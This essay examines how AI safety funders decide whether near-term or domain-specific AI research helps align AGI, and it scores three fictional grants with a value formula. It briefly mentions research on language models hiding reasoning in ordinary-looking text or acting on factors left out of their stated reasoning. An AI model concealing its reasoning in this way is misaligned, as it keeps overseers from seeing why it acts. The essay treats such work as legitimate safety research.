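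Peter Asaro's study of liability also mentioned self-driving cars, but it was about how the law should deal with harm, not how to stop a system causing it. At best it would help people govern AGI. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work, meant to put the subject on the national agenda. It's hard to see that as a first step towards alignment. But the institute had planned to spend about 15% of the programme's money on education and outreach, so the summit had a place even if it had little to do with advanced AI.

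Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the grant round after a year and a half. Grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, but these counts don't measure whether the work helped. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and later joined Open Philanthropy, gave a low-confidence opinion of the projects without studying them in depth. Dewey singled out 13 of the 37 projects: four that seemed especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more that looked worth funding and unlikely to have happened otherwise.

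The six projects on policy and strategy came out worse. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have paid for them itself, and it thought some of them would have gone ahead anyway. The institute had tried to avoid funding such work by telling applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for government or corporate funding, and by asking finalists to list their current and pending grants. That helps, but a list of grants doesn't show who would fund a project if the institute turned it down.

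Open Philanthropy also became more worried about proposals that are "nominally" about AI safety, in which researchers continue work they would have done anyway. This is predictable when funders reward relevance to AI safety, because it is much easier to describe a project differently than to change it.

The Future of Life Institute considerably narrowed its second call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). It explained that many new groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but that most of the attention was going to immediate problems and relatively little to AGI.

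| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made | 37, worth $6.5 million to $7 million | 10, worth $2 million |
| Size of project grants on offer | About $100,000 to $500,000 | About $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Near-term work | Had priority if it was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions | Had to be a "necessary stepping stone" towards safe AGI |
| Planned share for computer science | About 50% | About 70%, including related technical fields |

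The institute also warned against "fishing for money", meaning recasting an existing research programme to fit the theme. It would refuse such proposals and stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten grant winners. None of the projects was about jobs, bias or liability. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter's mathematical work on controlling a superintelligent agent. The Anh Han received $224,747 to model races between AI developers, and later published work on when regulating such a race would help and when it would only hold back useful research.

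Only one abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* mentions cars, noting that passengers differ in how cautiously they want a self-driving car to drive. The abstract appears to belong to Dorsa Sadigh's project, which received $250,000. The researchers planned to learn what different people want by asking them to compare options, and then to test how well the resulting model worked in new situations. Cars were only an example, and the researchers could have used any other machine that has to satisfy several people.

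The stricter wording seems to have kept out projects like Vardi's summit. Taken literally, though, it's too strict, because hardly any single piece of research is necessary for safe AGI when somebody could usually find another way. Reviewers must have read "necessary" as something like "clearly useful". The wording might discourage honest applicants who take it literally, but not those willing to claim that their work is indispensable.

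### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy relied more on its staff's judgement than on a written test. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, explained why it would make AI a priority. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and thought it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He committed mainly the time of senior staff, with no fixed budget.

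Karnofsky put misuse and accidents first. He was less inclined to work on job losses because they would probably develop gradually, so people could respond along the way, and because they were unlikely to become a global catastrophe and were somewhat less neglected. He called this ranking tentative.

The first reason looks weaker now. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that slow change could be dangerous because each step leaves people with less power to respond to the next. If that's right, governments would have more time to respond to a gradual loss of jobs, but less reason to do so. The third reason has held up better, at least for research on today's labour market that governments and universities already fund.

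Karnofsky listed driverless cars among the developments that could be very important without being transformative, and saw the chance to help with such developments as a side benefit. He also hoped that policy researchers could use nearer-term questions, such as how to prevent the misuse of drones and surveillance, to begin thinking about more powerful systems. Larks would presumably have preferred that they start with the powerful systems.

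*Navigating Transformative AI*, from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), reports more than 570 grants and describes four kinds of work that the fund supports: technical safety research, governance and policy, training and building up the field, and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. The fund lists "drastic societal change" among the dangers, alongside misuse and loss of control, so a study of mass unemployment could be in scope. But the fund's stated aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and prepare society for major advances, and a study of one firm's hiring software probably wouldn't meet it.

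After the name change, its list of recent grants included general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI and a University of Maryland study of whether language models can hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also included a project by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, on secure ways for outsiders to evaluate a language model. The OpenMined grant is the closest to domain work. An auditor could use such a tool to look for racial bias or for knowledge of how to make weapons, so the funder doesn't have to choose between the two. Karvonen's grant was similar, because the hiring-bias experiments it helped pay for also tested whether models reveal their reasons.

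Some critics think nobody can apply a test of AGI relevance yet, because nobody knows how AGI will work. They point out that a hundred times more research on the rule-based AI of the 1990s would have taught us little about AGI, and they suspect that research on today's models will teach us just as little. But today's models are still improving fast, so it's a reasonable bet that the first AGI will have a good deal in common with them. The objection would be serious if progress had stalled, and it still applies to proposals that depend on the details of one model.

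### The National Science Foundation's programme

The 2015 round may have had some influence on public funders. According to Open Philanthropy's review, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author, partly because of an open letter that the institute had organised. Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grants themselves had contributed to this.

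In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. It sought learning systems that researchers could show, with high confidence, to be safe, including in extreme conditions that ordinary tests leave out. It also invited work on monitoring systems after deployment and on inspecting a model's internal logic. Applicants didn't have to mention AGI.

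The first awards, announced that October, came to $10.9 million. A University of Virginia team won one to generate difficult traffic situations and use them to find and fix weaknesses in self-driving software. Another went to Harvard for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI in both the near and the long term. There is an obvious case that the Harvard project could help align AGI. The Virginia project might also help if its way of searching for failures works on a general-purpose agent, but that would need to be tested.

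People who follow alignment research disagreed about how many of the projects were relevant to AGI. In one online discussion, a participant disputed the claim that only one was, judging from the abstracts that most were potentially relevant. The participant argued that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped evaluate the proposals and were unlikely to have chosen many irrelevant ones, and noted that some researchers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, see no sharp divide between near-term and AGI safety.

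The argument about Open Philanthropy's staff isn't very convincing. A partner in a government programme has to work within the published criteria, which rewarded safety in learning systems generally. If a proposal like Virginia's met those criteria well, a reviewer who cared only about AGI would have had few grounds to reject it. "Potentially relevant" is also a low standard that almost any method for making a learning system safer would meet.

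Co-funding still has advantages. Open Philanthropy got a large public body to spend its own money on safety, and reached engineers who would never have answered a call for AGI proposals. If half of a partner's money goes to projects that also help align AGI, and the partner would otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to safety, the funder may achieve more than it could alone. The risk is that governments change their minds, as Britain did when its AI institute stopped working on bias. There seems to be no public review of these awards like the one Open Philanthropy wrote about the 2015 round, which is a pity because researchers could now check the point in dispute.

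### Larks's donations in 2019

Larks's giving shows how the rule works for a donor who supports whole organisations. Larks published the decisions for 2019 in rot13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that readers could form their own opinions before decoding the text.

Larks planned to give again to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, despite noting that a considerable part of its work was on near-term issues. CHAI also had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for more than two years at the roughly $2.15 million it expected to spend in 2020. Larks was generally sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months' worth of funding. Larks liked CHAI's research and its contact with mainstream AI researchers, but the deciding reason was that there were few opportunities to fund technical safety work.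 Google DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent work, in Larks's view, but a small donor's money would have made no difference to them.

So near-term work counted against CHAI without ruling it out. Suppose a third of an organisation's spending goes to work a donor doesn't value, and the rest produces 9 units of value per $1,000. A general donation then produces 6 units per $1,000. The donor would do better to fund a purely technical group of the same quality if one needs the money, but the general donation is still worth making if the next best option produces 4.

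Larks decided against donating to CSER, the Cambridge centre, because its research was "just not focused enough" to justify a donation for AI risk. Its output that year ranged from animal feed to climate diplomacy to the philosophy of luck. Most of this was unrelated to AI of any kind, so the problem wasn't too much near-term AI work. Larks did plan to give to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had published a paper on deflecting asteroids with nuclear weapons. Breadth apparently mattered less there because the institute spent only about $250,000 a year and its output on a small budget had impressed Larks in the past.

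Relevance to AGI wasn't sufficient either. Larks had given for years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was about as far from domain work as possible, but stopped in 2019 because it had begun keeping most of its results secret, which prevents donors from judging whether the research helps.

### How the amount of money changes the answer

It's hard to say which side has more money today, or which is more neglected, because the published sums count different things and none is a total for its field. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in one call. That figure excludes its policy grants, all other donors and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. The British institute started a separate fund for alignment research that July with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. For work on present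 harms, the $500 million promised to Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, but it also covers culture, education and security, and it excludes government grants and companies' spending on legal compliance.

Whether a funder pays for a borderline proposal depends on its budget and the competing proposals, as well as the proposal's quality. Suppose ten proposals cost $200,000 each, and a study of bias ranks eighth. A funder with $1 million can pay for only the top five, while a funder with $2 million can pay for all ten. If the second funder then receives five stronger proposals, the study drops to thirteenth and is no longer funded.

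About eight of the 37 winning projects in 2015 would have missed the cut-off without Open Philanthropy's money. By the end of their first year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That's encouraging, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish the same figure for the other 29, so it isn't clear whether the eight were any worse.

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that hundreds of people whose wealth depends on AI companies would soon have large sums to give away, with billions of dollars in new donations expected. He wants more people and money to go into problems beyond the usual AI safety work, such as gradual disempowerment and AI-driven persuasion. But he warned that these areas can't absorb much yet because they have few organisations or training programmes.

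That suggests good proposals will be scarcer than money for funders, as they were for Larks in 2019. This strengthens the case for funding borderline work, but less than it may seem. If several rich funders are all short of proposals, a decent study of hiring software is more likely to find another backer, so any one funder's grant makes less difference. The study may also occupy researchers who could be working on alignment, and they are harder to replace than money. And once people learn that AGI funders have money to spare, those funders will receive more proposals of the kind that worried Open Philanthropy in 2017.

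A funder with money left over can also keep it for next year or spend it on getting better proposals. Coefficient Giving is advertising for founders to start new organisations and has published a list of projects it wants. In 2019 Larks wanted more grants for doctoral students. Saving the money or seeking better proposals seems better than lowering the standard until the budget runs out, unless the funder thinks AGI is so close that new people wouldn't be ready in time.

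### Wording a new call

The 2015 round also had problems that had nothing to do with relevance. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and GiveWell suspected that this pressure on budgets was one reason some strong applicants withdrew. Many of the three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. The institute also had to pay out Musk's money in three equal yearly installments, so it couldn't spend all of it if it chose any shorter projects. Funders should settle grant sizes and payment schedules before announcing a call.

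For the part on relevance, a funder who wants only work that helps align AGI could write something like this:

> Applicants may study any AI system, including one built for a single task. They must name a way in which AGI could fail, explain which part of their result would help prevent or detect that failure, and propose a test on a current general-purpose model. They must say in advance what outcome would count against them. They must also list the other funders they have approached and say what they will do if we turn them down. We will reject existing research that has only been given a new description, and we may leave money unspent if too few proposals meet this standard.

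A funder who also cares about other routes to catastrophe should add a separate category for laws and institutions, because Asaro's study of liability couldn't meet these terms and Asaro shouldn't have to claim that it does. Applicants in that category could instead explain who would use their results and how that would make a catastrophe less likely.

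## Working through three grant decisions with numbers

Even a well-worded call will attract proposals that are strong on one question and weak on another. A funder can compare them by giving each answer a number. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, has used fictional grants to show donors what it would support at different budgets. The three proposals below and their numbers are also fictional, and the formula doesn't come from any funder.

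### The formula

Value = a(tT + gG + D) + ksC

- **a** is the share of the work that wouldn't otherwise happen.
- **t** is the chance that the result helps align AGI, and **T** is what that help would be worth.
- **g** is the chance that it makes AGI safer by some other route, and **G** is what that would be worth.
- **D** is the benefit to people now.
- **k** is the chance that the grant earns its authors credibility on AGI and that they use it.
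- **s** is the chance that the domain still counts as AI by then.
- **C** is what the credibility would be worth.

Suppose each proposal costs $200,000, and the best alternative grant of that size scores 100. T and G are both 300, and C is 200 because a hearing is only a chance to persuade somebody. T and G are higher than the alternative's score because scores also account for the chance that a grant fails, and most do. For example, a plain alignment project with a = 2/3 and t = 1/2 would score 2/3 × 1/2 × 300 = 100.

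The credibility term isn't multiplied by a, because credibility goes to whoever does the work. If a software company would have audited its own hiring tool without the grant, the world gets the findings either way. But without the grant, the invitations to speak go to the company's engineers, who may have no interest in AGI. This reasoning fails if the applicants would have found the money elsewhere, since they would then have earned the credibility anyway.

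For the same reason, k has to be the difference that the grant makes. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* shows how much this can differ from the chance of success. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used its software to estimate the chance that outsiders would act on the work of groups behind 18 AI safety proposals open in July 2026, with and without a donation. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had an estimated 78% chance of seeing journalism it supported cited in two official proceedings without the donation, and 81% if the donor met its full request. For ControlAI, which asks politicians to sign statements about AI risk, the estimated chance of reaching 250 signatures rose from 39% to 70%. The donation therefore adds 31 percentage points for ControlAI and only 3 for Tarbell, even though Tarbell is more likely to succeed.

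| | Vehicle robustness | Bias audit | Job-displacement study |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of the work itself | 6 | 72 | 30 |
| Value of credibility | 20 | 36 | 54 |
| Total | 26 | 108 | 84 |

### Vehicle robustness

A university team wants to help self-driving cars detect unfamiliar scenes. Carmakers need this for their own products, so a is only 0.2. The team has no plan to try the method on anything but cars.

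0.2 × (0.1 × 300) + 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 6 + 20 = 26

The funder should reject this grant, mostly for reasons other than the AI effect. Even if people were certain to keep calling self-driving cars AI, which would make s equal to 1, the total would be only 46. A higher t would not help much either. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that events its staff had thought 10% to 20% likely happened 25% of the time, so perhaps funders' low guesses tend to be too low. But doubling t would raise the total only to 32.

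The team could rescue the proposal by changing the project. Suppose it published a method that carmakers would have kept to themselves, which raises a to 0.7. That alone gives 41. Suppose instead that it designed the method for general-purpose agents as well as cars, which raises t to 0.4. That alone gives 44. Doing both gives 0.7 × 120 + 20 = 104. Because a and t are multiplied together, an applicant who fixes only one of these problems will probably gain little.

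### A bias audit that looks inside the model

The second team wants to audit language models that screen job applicants. It would use interpretability methods to find factors that affect a model's decision but don't appear in its written reasoning. Employers have little reason to pay for this, and AGI developers would also want to know about such hidden factors.

0.6 × (0.4 × 300) + 0.2 × 0.9 × 200 = 72 + 36 = 108

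The answer is a narrow yes, and here Larks's doubt can change it. The total is 72 + 40s, which drops below 100 if s is less than 0.7. On these figures, someone who thinks automated hiring will soon seem like ordinary office software should turn the audit down.

But the formula assumes the worst case for the AI effect, in which the authors lose all their credibility once people stop calling their subject AI. If they kept half, s would have to fall below 0.4 before the total dropped below 100. Hiring software built on a general-purpose model seems unlikely to lose the AI label that fast.

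A donor who gives credibility no weight gets a total of 72 and declines to fund the audit, but would fund it if t were at least 0.56. A change of 0.1 in t moves the total by 18 points, while the same change in s moves it by 4, so two donors who disagree about the audit would do better to argue about t than about what people will call AI.

### A job-displacement study

A group of economists wants to find out who would keep an income and political influence if AI took over much of a country's office work. Their research won't help align any AI, so t is zero. It might help people avoid gradually losing power to an economy that doesn't need them, so g is 0.2.

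0.5 × (0.2 × 300) + 0.3 × 0.9 × 200 = 30 + 54 = 84

The study falls short for a funder who counts only AGI safety. If the funder also cares about workers who will lose their jobs in the next few years, and values the full benefit to them, D, at 40, the total becomes 0.5 × (60 + 40) + 54 = 104. Any D above 32 is enough. Two funders who agree on all the facts can therefore make different decisions if only one of them has money for present harms.

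The study can also pass on factual grounds, with D at zero, if g is above about 0.31. A funder persuaded by "Gradual Disempowerment" might well choose a g that high, though the estimate should reflect this particular study rather than how worrying the problem is.

Nearly two-thirds of the 84 points come from credibility, so it matters who else would employ these economists. If there is an even chance that the same people would do the same study with a university's money, the credibility term halves to 27 and the total falls to 57. Adding the benefit to workers raises the total only to 77. The question of who else would employ them could matter more than the moral question, and it's much easier to answer.

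### How far to trust the totals

The most obvious weakness is that people have to guess the inputs, and those guesses can change the result a great deal. GiveWell, for example, has to guess the chance that somebody else would pay for malaria medicine. Its *The fungibility question* (2024) rates the medicine at about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto, Nigeria, but only 11 times in Togo, partly because another funder is more likely to pay for it there.

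Forecasters have less evidence to work from when they assess AI grants. FutureSearch compared its forecaster with an ordinary Claude Code agent on a proposal from the GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to develop ways of proving how a model was trained. FutureSearch gave an 11% chance that, without a donation, a recognised outside body would use or formally cite the work by the end of 2028. Claude found that the lab's chief executive advises the EU on enforcing the AI Act, and gave 28%. A similar disagreement about k would decide the outcome for the bias audit, which scores 92 with k at 0.11 and 122 with k at 0.28.

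Funders' forecasts are only a little better than guesswork. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about grants and later scored. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.217. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored about 0.25. The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but events they had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of those.

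A funder can rely on rough guesses when the margin is wide. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* works through a grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators have to validate the scanner, use it, and then get lead out of the paint on sale. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives an expected benefit per dollar about 6,500 times that of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's minimum is 2,000 times, so the estimate could be three times too high and the grant would still pass, whereas the bias audit passes by 8%.

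Even that 8% may not be real. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, warns about the "optimizer's curse": a funder who picks the highest estimates will tend to pick ones that are too high. Suppose ten proposals are each worth 80, and the funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 111 on average. So a funder who found the audit by scoring many applications should trust its estimate of 108 less than one who received a single proposal.

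Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* distinguishes two ways of making decisions. Sequence thinking takes a best guess on each of a series of questions and accepts whatever follows, as the formula does. This makes assumptions easy to see, but one bad guess can determine the result. Cluster thinking weighs several ways of looking at a decision and limits how much any one of them can count. Under cluster thinking, the vehicle proposal fails from nearly every angle, and the audit is a close call that needs more evidence. Similarly, GiveWell (2017) builds models partly to make sure it has thought about the relevant issues, and it doesn't decide on the estimates alone.

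#### Credibility can be negative

The formula includes the chance that a grant earns no credibility, but not the chance that it damages credibility. A team that hides its interest in AGI could lose the trust of the officials it hoped to advise and damage other AGI groups. If there's a 5% chance of a loss as large as the hoped-for gain, the audit loses 0.05 × 200 = 10 points and drops to 98. The job study depends more on officials' trust, so a funder might put the risk at 10%, which lowers the study's score from 84 to 64.

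#### The same benefit can appear twice

If a finance ministry adopts the economists' plan, the funder might count the adoption twice, under g because the plan protects people's influence and under k because the ministry listened. The adoption should count only towards g unless the ministry later asks the economists about AGI.

Two funders can also each count the same benefit in full. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, considers a donor who would give nothing without both its own work and GiveWell's. It credits itself with the whole donation to judge how much effort the donor is worth, but admits that people disagree about this. The method can go wrong when two funders use it on one project. If the bias audit costs $400,000 and two funders would each have to pay half, each reasons that its $200,000 buys 108 points, since the audit can't happen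 without it. Together they give up alternatives worth 200 points to gain 108.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) corrects for this by subtracting the good that other funders' money would have done elsewhere. In its example, a charity's programme for a hypothetical pill saves 1,000 lives but draws in $5,000 of government money that would have saved 250 lives elsewhere, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. By the same rule, the first funder of the $400,000 audit should subtract the 100 points that the second funder's money would have produced elsewhere, which leaves 8 points.

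#### The alternative may not stay at 100

Everything above depends on what else the funder could fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down good proposals so that it can put its most important bets first, so its larger budget does not necessarily mean a lower standard for borderline projects. The main constraint on scaling up its impact is now staff time rather than money.

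A funder in that position should compare value per hour of staff time. If the audit takes 50 hours to assess and an alternative that scores 100 takes 10, the alternative has a much higher value per hour. Small funders with time to spare may be better placed to consider odd proposals, as long as they can judge the technical claims.

#### Some donors won't use one scale

The step from 84 to 104 in the job study puts lost jobs and human extinction on the same scale. Some donors think this can't be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test for this. Joseph Raz imagined somebody choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. A donor can try this with the job study and an alignment grant.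 If neither seems better, and the job study still wouldn't seem better if it helped a few more workers, the donor probably can't honestly enter a number for D. Other philosophers reply that the two options might be comparable, and that we don't know enough to compare them or our words are too vague.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* supports dividing money between moral views when they lack a shared scale. Separate budgets can still fund one grant together, without anyone deciding how many lost jobs equal one extinction. The job study is worth 84 for AGI safety alone, and $160,000 spent on the best alternative would be worth 80. So an AGI budget could reasonably pay $160,000 if a budget for present harms pays the other $40,000. Those managing the second budget only have to judge whether they could help workers more by spending the $40,000 another way.

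### Conditions and signs of failure

A grant's conditions should test the reason for funding it. The reason for funding the bias audit is mostly t, so the funder could first pay $40,000 for a trial with a general-purpose model on a task other than hiring, and release the remaining $160,000 only if the trial succeeds.

Suppose the trial reliably shows whether the method will help with alignment but earns no credibility by itself. It has a 40% chance of succeeding, in which case the full project is worth 0.6 × 300 + 36 = 216. If it fails, the funder spends the $160,000 on the best alternative, worth 80. The expected value is 0.4 × 216 + 0.6 × 80, or about 134, compared with 108 for paying everything at once. Even with s at zero, it would be 120, so a good trial makes the argument about the AI effect irrelevant to this decision. A less reliable trial would be worth less, and some methods can't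 be tested so cheaply.

| Reason for the grant | Condition | Sign at review that the reason has failed |
|---|---|---|
| It helps align AGI | A test on a current general-purpose model outside the original domain, with a failing result defined in advance | The method works only on the original product, or the team keeps postponing the test |
| It makes AGI safer by another route | A named institution and a decision that the result could change | The institution decides without using the work, or the result would only help one company |
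| Others wouldn't do it | A list of other funders approached, and publication of methods and data | Somebody else publishes much the same work, or the team had other money all along |
| It earns a hearing on AGI | A named audience, openness about motives, and a date for raising AGI | The audience asks the authors back, but only about cars, hiring or jobs |
| The domain will still count as AI | A plan to move on to newer systems | Only transport or employment officials still want the authors' advice |
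| It helps people now | A measure of the benefit, chosen beforehand | The report is finished, but no employer or agency has changed anything |

The audience needs to be specific enough for the funder to check. FutureSearch asked whether a named outsider would do something on the public record that relied on the group's work and took effort or money. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, this meant two leading AI companies or government institutes documenting their use of its tools in official evaluations, and passing citations didn't count. The economists could promise something similar, such as a finance ministry publishing a contingency plan by the end of 2028 that is based on their study. To justify the credibility term, they'd also have to predict that the ministry will consult them about advanced AI.

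Before paying, the funder should turn each reason it relies on into a prediction with an outcome, a probability and a date. Prieto describes a form for Open Philanthropy's staff to record all three, but notes that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Someone else should do the scoring. The dates should be generous, since GiveWell found that it and the organisations it funds often underestimate how long things take.

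A grant can appear successful even if the work was replaceable, meaning that others would have done it anyway. GiveWell directed $13 million to a programme that advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government was already working towards this, so it's hard to know how much difference the advice made. Similarly, if a carmaker adopts the vehicle team's method, the reviewer should ask what the carmaker's own engineers were about to release.

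Applicants whose first reason fails will often offer another. The bias team may report that its method didn't work outside hiring but that regulators loved the audit. That could be true, and it could be a good reason for somebody to fund more of the work. The AGI funder should still score the renewal again. With t cut to 0.05 and everything else unchanged, the score is 0.6 × 15 + 36 = 45. The team would need k above 0.5 to get back to 100, and it should be able to name the officials who have already asked it about AGI.
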